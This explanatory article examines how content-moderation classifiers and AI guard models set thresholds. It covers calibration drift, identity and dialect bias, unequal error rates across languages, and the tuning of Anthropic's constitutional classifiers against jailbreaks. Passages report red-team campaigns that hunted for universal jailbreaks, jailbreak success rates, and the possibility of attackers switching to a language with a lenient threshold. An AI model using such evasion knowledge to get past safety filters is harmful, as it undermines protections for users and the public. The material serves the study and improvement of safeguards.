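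A default threshold reflects the data on which the provider developed it. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of comments that was half toxic, a far higher share than in any ordinary comment section. If the scores were perfectly calibrated on that set, a comment scoring 0.8 would have an 80% probability of being toxic. On a news site where 2% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean a probability of only about 7.5%. Coral's users had a moderator who could catch the mistake, but a site that deleted everything above 0.8 would have no such check.

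OpenAI curates its training data so that the classifier works well on OpenAI's own products. Its guide to the service uses a frame from a war film as an example, and the frame scores above 0.8 for violence. The high score is correct under OpenAI's definition, which covers any depiction of death, violence or injury. A film archive or a support service for abused women would need a different cut-off for violence, and might need a different definition.

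Microsoft's *Transparency Note* gives no general accuracy figure because performance depends on each customer's data. It tells customers to measure their own error rates and check whether errors fall more heavily on particular groups, and it suggests starting with 50 examples per category. Fifty examples are too few for either task. If a filter flagged none of 50 harmless examples, its true false positive rate could still be nearly 6%, or up to 60,000 false refusals per million harmless requests. Dividing the 50 among eight identity groups would leave about six examples for each. Microsoft presents this as the first round of a longer process, but a small company may never run a second round.

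### An update under an unchanged cut-off

A carefully chosen threshold can become wrong when the provider updates its model. Suppose a forum hides comments that score 0.8 or more, and the provider releases a new model that ranks comments exactly as before but halves the odds behind every score. A comment that used to score 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) now scores 0.67 (2 to 1), so the forum no longer hides it. To reach 0.8 under the new model, a comment needs to have scored about 0.89 under the old one.

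| | Old model, cut-off 0.8 | New model, cut-off 0.8 | New model, cut-off 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments hidden | 1,200 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Toxic comments left visible | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Harmless comments hidden | 500 | 200 | 500 |

After the update, the number of hidden comments falls overnight from 1,700 to 1,000. Readers see 400 more toxic comments a day, but the forum's managers may think people have become more polite. Moving the cut-off to 0.67 restores the old results, but the managers would know to do this only if they had kept a sample of labelled comments and scored it again after the update.

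Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving its models version numbers that researchers could cite. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to test language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Because prompts moved in both directions, the new model must have ranked them differently, so no new threshold could have reproduced the old labels exactly. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) also found that combining the published prompt scores with new scores for models' answers could make those models look less toxic than if the same version had scored both.

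OpenAI warns customers that custom policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time", because it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint. The September 2024 change was especially large. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes an earlier version of the documentation, which told customers not to read the scores as probabilities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* then introduced scores calibrated to reflect the likelihood of a match. A cut-off of 0.5 chosen before that date could have meant something quite different afterwards. Customers who rely on OpenAI's flag don't have to reset anything, since OpenAI can adjust the flag along with the model, but they accept any change in how strict it is.

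Every site now leaving Perspective has the same problem, because a cut-off of 0.8 can't simply be transferred to another provider's scale. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets. A site could run some of those texts through its new service and look for the cut-off that best matches the decisions its old cut-off would have produced on Perspective's scores. This would preserve the site's old balance of errors as far as possible, including its flaws.

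### Identity words and dialect

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that an early version of Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Words for minorities often appear in abuse, so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. To measure this, Dixon and colleagues used templates to generate 77,000 sentences that mentioned different identities, half of them toxic. Jigsaw later held a public competition to reduce the problem, but progress was limited, at least at first. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) compared Perspective's scores with results from August 2017, about three years earlier, and found them very similar.

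Sap and colleagues (2019) found a related bias against African American English. Classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. The annotators were part of the cause, since they were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers pointed out its dialect. BSR suspected the same weakness in Meta's labels for Palestinian Arabic. A customer who tests a service with labels from similar annotators can miss false positives for the same reason.

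### The 2025 audit

*Lost in Moderation* tested whether commercial services had fixed these well-known faults. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries to five services: Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. They used four English datasets and compared results for eight groups. For three of the datasets, the table gives the false positive rate, then the share of hateful or toxic texts missed.

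| Service | Civil Comments (long, explicit) | HateXplain (short, explicit) | SBIC (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9% / 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55% |

Google's service was the strictest on all three datasets. It missed the fewest hateful texts but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The other services' false positive rates depended heavily on the dataset. Perspective wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless texts in Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw itself published, and about 42% in HateXplain. A customer who relied on the Civil Comments figure would get far more false positives than expected if their traffic resembled HateXplain.

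Changing the threshold would reduce only some of these errors. On ToxiGen, the fourth dataset, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones. Yet it scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. On HateXplain, Google's service scored the hateful text higher only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Moving the threshold there would reduce one kind of error only by adding many of the other.

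To isolate the effect of identity words, the researchers compared nearly 35,000 sentences that mentioned a minority with copies that named the corresponding majority group instead. Words for LGBTQ people raised the scores in every service and both sets of sentences, and "gay" raised them by an average of 0.24. With a cut-off of 0.7, that increase would flag a sentence that would otherwise score 0.5. The differences were mostly larger for harmless sentences than for hateful ones, which already scored high, so the bias mainly creates false positives and catches little additional hate speech. Training data is a likely cause. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity words were labelled hate speech.

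The researchers read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. The false positives included many neutral descriptions of minorities, replies that condemned hate, and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. Between 19% and 28% of each service's misses were implicit hate, such as stereotypes expressed in polite language. Positive words like "lucky" and "health" helped hide some of these.

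The audit's error rates depend on disputed labels. When the researchers reread the sample, they considered between 2% and 13% of each service's supposed false positives to be hateful, and between 7% and 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless. The datasets also contain far more hate than ordinary traffic does, so customers can't infer from them what precision they would get.

The products have changed too. OpenAI replaced its model a month after the tests ended. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Azure Content Moderator was a different product from today's Azure AI Content Safety. Google's Natural Language API is separate from the Gemini filters. The audit is therefore good evidence that identity bias persisted in several commercial products after years of publicity, but it doesn't measure the services now on sale.

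### Who suffers which error

With chatbots, a filter can suppress what a model writes as well as what a person posts. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested one traditional moderation service and four aimed at generative AI. They found that the services wrongly suppressed text about identity more often than other text, and that the type of mistake followed stereotypes. Text about disability was more likely to be flagged for self-harm or health, and text about non-Christian religions for violence or hate. A novelist could therefore get a self-harm warning for writing about a disabled character.

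The following table combines these results with those of *Lost in Moderation*. It shows the main pattern for each group, although individual services differ.

| Group | More common error | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Black people, including speakers of African American English | false positives | flags on neutral descriptions, dialect and reclaimed slurs |
| Muslims | false positives | identity words raise scores, most strongly at Amazon |
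| Jewish people | mainly false positives | Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts, only 200 of them hateful; some services also missed coded slurs |
| LGBTQ people | both | strongest effect of identity words, but implicit hate often missed |
| Disabled people | both | most services missed much of the hate; false flags from Google and for self-harm |
| Asian people | missed harms | hate often undetected, especially by Microsoft |
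| Latino people | missed harms | identity words often lowered scores; hate often undetected |
| Women | neither stands out | most accurate results of the eight groups |

Some groups suffer both errors, and changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. A lower threshold would catch more of the hate aimed at gay people but also hide more of what gay people write about themselves. Reducing both errors requires a better classifier, which only the provider can build.

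Some disagreements between services reflect different rules rather than mistakes. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared how seven systems, including Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint, scored more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often gave the same sentence very different scores, and the gaps were especially wide for some groups. The Annenberg School for Communication, where the researchers work, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation endpoint treated sentences that combined a slur with praise for the people it describes as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the praise. Customers who choose a provider therefore also choose its definition of hate speech, usually without comparing the alternatives.

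A provider also would not find one definition that every affected person accepts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that automated moderation fails to capture how attitudes towards reclaimed words vary within communities.

### Customer choice and responsibility

Customers need some control over the threshold because the harm from each kind of error differs between products. A reading tutor for eight-year-olds can decline a harmless question about a stabbing with little harm, but a legal research tool that declines to summarise a witness statement about one does not do what it is for. Under the cost-ratio rule, the tutor should have a much lower threshold, and a provider serving thousands of customers can't know the right ratio for each. Microsoft makes the same point by comparing games for children with games for adults.

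However, the available settings may not allow the choice a customer wants. Microsoft's severity definitions place neutral historical references to the Holocaust at Medium for violence, the same level as instructions for a violent act against a person. A history tutor that keeps the default may therefore block lessons on the Holocaust, and one that switches to High to allow them would also allow the instructions. Microsoft also rates violent terms in educational and historical contexts as Safe, so it is hard to predict how the filter will treat a particular lesson. Choosing Low for younger children could also block text that describes identity groups positively or defends them, since Microsoft places such text at Low in the hate category.

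The objection to customer choice is that it can leave nobody answerable for mistakes, since the customer can blame the provider's score while the provider blames the customer's threshold. *Lost in Moderation* quotes terms in which Google warned customers not to depend on its Natural Language scores and denied responsibility for their use in business decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that its model may be biased against some demographic groups and describes adding artificial training examples to reduce the problem, but its information for developers includes no error rates by group. A customer told to look for bias would have to assemble the test data and pay for the labelling, and could not retrain the model even after finding a problem.

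Customers can struggle to find out which system made a mistake. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained that a Microsoft-hosted model was refusing requests about booking medical appointments, although the violence and self-harm filters were at their most permissive setting. The refusal may have come from the model rather than the filters. A patient using the booking service would have even less information about the cause of a refusal.

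Responsibility would be divided more fairly if each party answered for what it controls. The customer knows who its users are and how a refusal affects them, so it should answer for the threshold and for handling appeals. The provider should answer for how well the scores separate harmful from harmless text. It should also publish error rates at each setting and for each group, and give notice before those rates change. Without those figures, a customer adjusting the threshold is mostly guessing. *Lost in Moderation* calls for clearer guidance and raises the question of whether providers should be liable for systematic errors in the services they sell.

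Publishing more exposes a provider to more criticism. Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw released data, model descriptions and its own bias tests. The volume of criticism therefore doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors.

Perspective's errors will also outlast the service, because Google and DeepMind, among others, used it to remove toxic text from the data on which they trained language models. It flagged African American English and LGBTQ content too often, so this filtering removed a disproportionate share of both, which can leave models worse at understanding the people who write that way. Researchers then often used Perspective to evaluate the resulting models, which was a poor way to detect what the filter had removed. None of the people affected were customers of the service, so they could not adjust the threshold.

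## Guard models that apply one threshold to many languages

A company can avoid depending on a moderation service by downloading an open guard model and running it on its own computers. It can then read every score, test the model freely and set its own threshold. But the developer still supplies the default threshold, which is normally the same for every language the model covers. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, supports 119 languages and dialects, and a single threshold can produce different error rates for speakers of each one.

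### From the model's output to a verdict

PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, can return a probability that a request is harmful, which a cut-off of 0.5 converts to a verdict. Qwen3Guard generates one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. A guard that checks an answer while the main model is still generating it scores every token (a word or part of a word), so it needs a rule for combining the scores.

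The English version of HaloGuard 2.0, which Astroware AI released in November 2026, stops an answer if one token scores 0.975 or more, or if two in a row score 0.70 or more. The higher cut-off catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches answers that gradually become harmful. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report choosing both cut-offs by trying a grid of values on six English test sets. Their 17-language version flags an answer in any language when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675, so it can't flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

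### Why the same cut-off treats languages differently

Suppose a guard scores 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful texts in each of two languages. The figures in this table are invented.

| Score | Language A, harmless | Language A, harmful | Language B, harmless | Language B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 850 | 20 | 600 | 120 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 120 | 150 | 250 |
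| 0.7 or more | 10 | 800 | 50 | 450 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts in language A and misses 8% of harmful ones. In language B, it wrongly flags 20% and misses 30%. Raising B's threshold to 0.7 would lower its false positive rate to 5%, the same as A's, but the guard would miss 55% of harmful texts. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 instead would cut misses to 12% but wrongly flag 40% of harmless texts. The scores of harmless and harmful texts in B overlap too much for any of these thresholds to give its speakers both error rates as low as A's.

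If a guard model scores all texts higher in one language than in another, a higher threshold for that language solves the problem. A separate threshold does little if the model can't reliably score harmful texts above harmless ones within the language. Testers check for this by measuring how often the model scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found both problems in one open toxicity classifier. Its typical score for harmless texts that resemble hate speech was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It also ranked hateful texts above these harmless ones only 52% to 64% of the time, depending on the language, so a separate threshold for Portuguese would have helped little.

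Scores overlap partly because some languages have little training data. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Chinese and English make up almost half of the 1.19 million training examples. Thai accounts for 2.5%, and all the languages outside the 13 largest together make up 5.6%. In most of its 119 languages, Qwen3Guard depends on what the underlying language model had already learned.

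Much of the rest of the data is machine-translated. The Qwen team translated examples into 15 more languages, and *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of guards for Polish, notes that PolyGuard also relies heavily on translation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), on Astroware's earlier guard for requests, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated matching harmless examples as well.

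Translations are hardest to check in the languages with the least data. In a trial with Amharic, an automated checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the developers switched that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Translation models also tend to turn slang into polished prose, and a guard model trained on that prose may misclassify what people actually write. The developers tried to prevent this polishing with explicit instructions.

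People also mix languages and scripts. HaloGuard 1.0's translation instructions required Hindi in the Devanagari script, never in the Latin letters that many people use to type informal Hindi. Translated English abuse also contains few local slurs and idioms. Even in English, classifiers can do worse on less familiar usage. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which four classifiers judged harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs right.

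### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on a company's policy. The company treats this content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Switching modes has the same effect as moving a threshold between two fixed positions.

To create the "controversial" label, the Qwen team split its training data in two. On each half it trained a strict model and a lenient one, by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and used them to label the other half. It applied the "controversial" label where the two models disagreed, so the label reflects disagreement between versions of a Qwen model, which may not match disagreement among people. If both models misclassify a harmless Swahili idiom as a threat, the training label is "unsafe", and switching to loose mode won't help the person who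 used the idiom.

The gap between the two modes also varies by language. The following F1 scores are for the 8-billion-parameter model on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts.

| Language | Strict | Loose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 | 11.5 |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 62.4 | 28.2 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
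| Average of 30 smaller languages | 83.9 | 43.9 | 40.0 |

Loose mode can only remove flags, so its lower scores must come from missing more harmful content. A company that accepted the 17-point loss after testing both modes in English would not expect a 45-point loss in Arabic.

Loose mode sometimes does as well as strict mode, or better. On a test of chatbots' answers in 17 languages, the two modes scored within about two points of each other in every language listed. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports loose mode ahead in its own multilingual comparison, where the same model scored 91.1 for Arabic in loose mode and 80.8 in strict mode. This suggests that strict mode mostly added false positives there. The Qwen team also found that the better mode varied between English test sets, which it attributes to different definitions of harm. A company therefore has to test both modes on its own traffic,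 in each language.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing product, objects that Qwen3Guard's two modes don't allow fine adjustment or a different setting for each category of harm. Sabadin and colleagues obtained graded scores from Qwen3Guard for their ranking tests, so the model can support finer thresholds. A company that wanted them would have to do the engineering and find labelled examples for setting them.

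### Error rates by language

Sabadin and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard on test sentences that native speakers had written or checked in 11 languages. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to condemn it. The hateful ones, 138 to 145 per language, contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows the share of harmless sentences each model flagged, then the share of hateful ones it missed.

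| Language | Harmless sentences | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | PolyGuard, cut-off 0.5 | Hateful ranked above harmless (Qwen3Guard / PolyGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 973 | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% | 84% / 87% |
| Spanish | 419 | 30.5% / 9.3% | 63.5% / 4.3% | 81% / 82% |
| Mandarin | 418 | 23.0% / 24.3% | 61.2% / 5.7% | 80% / 77% |
| Arabic | 882 | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 59% / 59% |
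| Hindi in Latin letters | 418 | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% | 54% / 54% |

Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but it also missed more than three-quarters of the Hindi hate speech. Someone who counted only false positives would conclude that the guard treated Hindi speakers best. Strict mode would catch more hate speech, but with the smallest Qwen3Guard model, it also flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the languages.

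Larger models helped more in English than in Arabic or Hindi. Between the smallest Qwen3Guard and the 8B version, ranking improved from 73% to 84% in English but only from 55% to 59% in Arabic, and not at all in Hindi. Individual native speakers could judge the Arabic sentences, averaging 86% accuracy across the two kinds.

The researchers describe PolyGuard as both over-flagging and under-protecting Arabic, but the evidence for under-protection is much stronger. When they shuffled the results among languages, chance alone produced differences in false positives as large as those they observed for PolyGuard. The differences in missed hate were too large to be due to chance.

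These figures also overstate the false positives that ordinary users would see, because every harmless sentence was designed to resemble hate speech. Both guards are built to screen requests to a chatbot, and hate speech is only one of the things they screen for. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that develops harm-detection systems, although they did not test its products.

HaloGuard 2.0 is a clearer case of a guard making both kinds of error more often in one language. Lenin and colleagues tested it on PolyGuardPrompts, which contains the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, with harmful answers in about 17% of them. In English, the guard wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless answers and missed 4.6% of harmful ones. In Hindi, it wrongly flagged 12.8% and missed 22.2%. That is roughly 180 wrong flags and 63 misses in Hindi, compared with 67 and 13 in English. About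 55% of the answers it flagged in Hindi were harmful, compared with about 80% in English. Thai was the next worst, with 10% of harmless answers wrongly flagged and 12% of harmful ones missed.

The earlier HaloGuard 1.0 leaned much further towards false positives. The smaller of its two models flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, against 22.1% in English. It missed 5.8% of harmful requests in Indic languages, 8.7% in Southeast Asian ones and 0.3% in English. The larger model, five times the size, still flagged more than half of the harmless requests in both non-English groups, and missed more of the harmful ones than the smaller model did. The developers' headline false positive rate of 4.3% for English comes from different test sets.

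Several guards have F1 scores for the answers in PolyGuardPrompts.

| Guard | English | Arabic | Average of 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.7 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.4 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 77.7 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, loose) | 78.9 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual (0.8B) | 87.1 | 82.7 | 83.1 |

Meta's Llama Guard supports eight languages, according to *PL-Guard*, and Arabic isn't one of them. PolyGuard scores almost equally in English and Arabic on this benchmark, but it ranked Arabic hate speech barely better than chance in the test by Sabadin and colleagues. Similar results across languages on one kind of content therefore don't guarantee similar results on another. HaloGuard 2.0's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because its developers based part of its training data on mistakes it had made on this benchmark.

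Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote the test cases for *BabelSafe* directly in 13 language settings instead of translating them, and based them on local AI regulations and policies. On the simplest requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 30% of violations, Qwen3Guard 8B 44% and PolyGuard 67%, with false positive rates of 4%, 6% and 22%. When the researchers rewrote the requests as plausible professional enquiries, the three guards caught 16%, 4% and 21%. The researchers' own guard, BabelGuard-7B, caught 97%, but it had been trained on similar cases and was given the relevant rule with each one. The other guards were applying their own definitions of harm, so some of the violations they "missed" were outside those definitions.

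*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that the multilingual guards PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed a larger share of harm in English than in the other languages tested.

Small tests can also exaggerate differences. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared Qwen's guard with human labels and found 100% agreement in Korean, 86% in Bengali and 70% in Swahili. With only 50 prompts per language, the true figure for Swahili could be from about 56% to 81%. The annotators also read Korean translations of every answer, so they might have missed meaning lost in translation. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a guard had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 cases in each would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages.

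### Why the error rates can't all be equal

Even a guard that understood every language equally well could not make all its error rates equal if some languages had more harmful traffic than others. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of all exchanges, the guard correctly flags a share r × b and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − b). Precision is the correct share of all flags:

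precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Solving for f gives:

f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × r

If two languages have the same precision and recall, the last two terms are identical, so the false positive rates can match only if the base rates do. The exceptions are a guard that produces no false positives and one that catches nothing. Suppose recall is 90% and precision is 50% in two languages with 100,000 exchanges each.

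| | Language C | Language D |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 900 of 99,000 | 90 of 99,900 |
| False positive rate | 0.91% | 0.09% |

Suppose 1% of exchanges in language C are harmful, compared with 0.1% in language D. If a guard has the same precision and recall in both languages, a harmless exchange is about ten times as likely to be flagged in C as in D. If the guard instead has a false positive rate of 0.09% and a recall of 90% in both, its precision is about 91% in C and 50% in D. An auditor who looked only at precision would conclude that the guard was biased against speakers of D.

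Somebody therefore has to decide which rate to equalise. Where a flag leads straight to a refusal, equal false positive rates are the most defensible aim, because everyone with a harmless request then has the same chance of being refused. Where a person reviews each flag, equal precision has the advantage that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every language. Potential victims have the most to gain from equal recall. Meta put their interests first when it lowered its threshold for Palestinian comments.

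A company may not know the base rate of harmful content in each language. If it estimates these rates from its guard model's flags, it will overestimate the harm in any language the model over-flags, and the extra flags will then seem justified.

This conflict doesn't show up in translated benchmarks such as PolyGuardPrompts, because every language has the same conversations and so the same base rate. These benchmarks also make precision look high. If 1% of live traffic were harmful and HaloGuard 2.0's false-positive and false-negative rates stayed the same, about 17% of its English flags and 6% of its Hindi flags would be correct.

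### What the remedies cost

Using a separate threshold for each language takes little compute, but setting those thresholds requires labelled examples. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that it takes about 200 cases to detect that a language's error rate is 10 points above a baseline of 10%. A company measuring both kinds of error would need 400 cases per language, or 47,600 for the 119 languages Qwen3Guard covers. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many. The system must also recognise the language of each message, which is difficult when people mix two. Attackers could also switch to the language with the most lenient threshold.

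How much a separate threshold for each language helps depends on how well the guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. Where it ranks them well but its scores are too high, a separate threshold can remove most of the excess false positives. For Arabic hate speech, which Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard rank only slightly better than chance, a separate threshold would mostly reduce one type of error by increasing the other. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each English test set raised the average F1 by only about three points. They kept a single rule because there is no way to tell, when a guard is in use, which test set a request resembles.

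Recalibrating a guard for each language would make one threshold imply the same cost ratio in all of them. This needs little computing power, but the gains so far are small. Liu and colleagues tried three methods on the original Llama Guard's judgements of answers from ten chatbots. The average calibration gap fell from 31.7 points to 29.0 with temperature scaling, to 28.6 with a method that corrects for the label the guard tends to give an empty input, and to 31.3 with one that uses the average score of a batch. The batch method doubled the gap on one chatbot's answers. These tests compared chatbots rather than languages, but they suggest that a correction may not carry over from one kind of text to another.

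Local annotators can find errors that translated tests miss, and their labels can be used to retrain the guard, but hiring them is the most expensive remedy. Zhao and colleagues checked the labels in BabelSafe, a benchmark of 51,000 cases, by having ten people judge each of 80 cases per language, which took 10,400 judgements. The annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. Native speakers don't always agree with one another. French annotators rated 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences in the hate speech test as hateful, so a company would still have to decide whose judgement to follow.

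Better training data can reduce both misses and false positives. A second round of training on corrected examples cut misses by the multilingual HaloGuard 2.0 from 1,531 to 360 and false positives from 1,999 to 1,482, though its performance in Hindi remained far behind that in other languages. Some of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark, since the model's failures on it guided the new examples.

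Translating every message into English before scoring it lets a company use its strongest classifier and a single threshold. This adds the cost and delay of a second model to every message, and translation mistakes can lead to wrong scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports several translation failures from the preparation of its training data. Translation models typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful texts in a language, with higher rates in languages with little data, and one provider's Yoruba output was repetitive nonsense more than a quarter of the time. In a live system, the company would have to block those messages or let them through unchecked. If the translator softened a threat, the guard would miss it, and if it translated an affectionate insult literally, the guard could wrongly flag it. Speakers of the languages with the weakest translation, often those the guard already serves worst,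 would bear most of these errors.

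## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, 2025 to early 2026

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers detect only help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while most guard models are meant to cover every common kind of harm. A single miss in this domain could contribute to many deaths, so the cost-ratio rule would lead to a very low threshold and many false refusals. An early prototype worked that way and refused about 44% of traffic. For later versions, Anthropic's researchers mostly started by deciding how many harmless requests they were willing to refuse.

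### From written rules to a trained classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a constitution, a written list of what the classifier should block and allow. Their published example concerns chemical weapons and forbids help with obtaining, producing or using the most tightly controlled chemicals. The list of allowed topics is much longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines and fireworks. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because the researchers wanted this classifier to detect only chemical weapons.

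A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for the topics on both lists. The researchers have these examples translated, paraphrased and reworked in the style of known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the results along with ordinary harmless text. Because the harmful examples are artificial, Anthropic can change the classifiers' scope by rewriting the lists and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real harmful requests.

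The first system used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. After every token, the output classifier scored whether the complete answer would be harmful, and it cut the answer off at the first score above the threshold. A long harmless answer could therefore trigger a false positive at any of hundreds of tokens. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, harmful information appeared before the cut-off in only 1.17%.

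### How refusals fell from 44%

Sharma and colleagues chose the prototype's thresholds to resist attack. They invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the search, by the researchers' estimate, and did not find one. But the prototype's 44% refusal rate means 4.4 million refusals in ten million exchanges, and the researchers considered it impractical.

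Anthropic's researchers then lengthened the list of allowed topics, added training data, rewrote the examples in more ways and reset the thresholds. For the same weapons domain, the new system refused about 1.74% of production traffic, and fewer of the attacks recorded during the prototype's trial succeeded against it. The attack comparison favours the new system because participants had designed those attacks against the prototype.

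The version with the best-known results covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed about 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Some of the improvement in refusals over the 1.74% figure probably comes from the narrower scope rather than a better classifier.

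The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. Anthropic noted in its summary that the increase was not statistically significant, which means the sample was too small to rule out chance. That is weak evidence that the classifiers caused no extra refusals, since a classifier can add refusals but not remove them. If the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.23 to 0.59 points, or 23,000 to 59,000 extra refusals per ten million conversations.

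### The refusal rate as a budget

To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals than the unguarded model on WildChat conversations with several turns
- at most 5% of single WildChat requests refused
- at most 5 points more refusals than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

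Together, these limits form a budget of false refusals.

Anthropic would have struggled to start from missed harm instead, because it had no figure for that harm and therefore no cost ratio to apply. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company can't put a well-founded figure on the risk of catastrophe, and that a precise target for robustness is hard to identify.

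The budget also determines who benefits when the classifier improves. If the number of false refusals stays fixed, a better classifier catches more attacks but refuses users with harmless questions as often as before. If Anthropic had fixed recall instead, the same improvement would have meant fewer refusals for those users.

Anthropic first used the classifiers in a product with Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. They initially covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The classifiers' constitution had a third category between forbidden and allowed, for uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to making weapons. Much research on dangerous pathogens presumably belongs there, so Anthropic's labels for that category may matter more to a virologist than the threshold does.

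The safeguards' stated scope excluded single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, but Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards often blocked those facts anyway. These refusals are false positives by the company's definition, even though the questions sound alarming.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues presented the successor system in January 2026. It is a two-stage cascade in which a probe screens all traffic and an exchange classifier checks what the probe passes on to it. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they are more accurate than either alone. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to block a harmless answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation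 Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation.

The researchers tested four systems while developing this design. A "serious weakness" in the table is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

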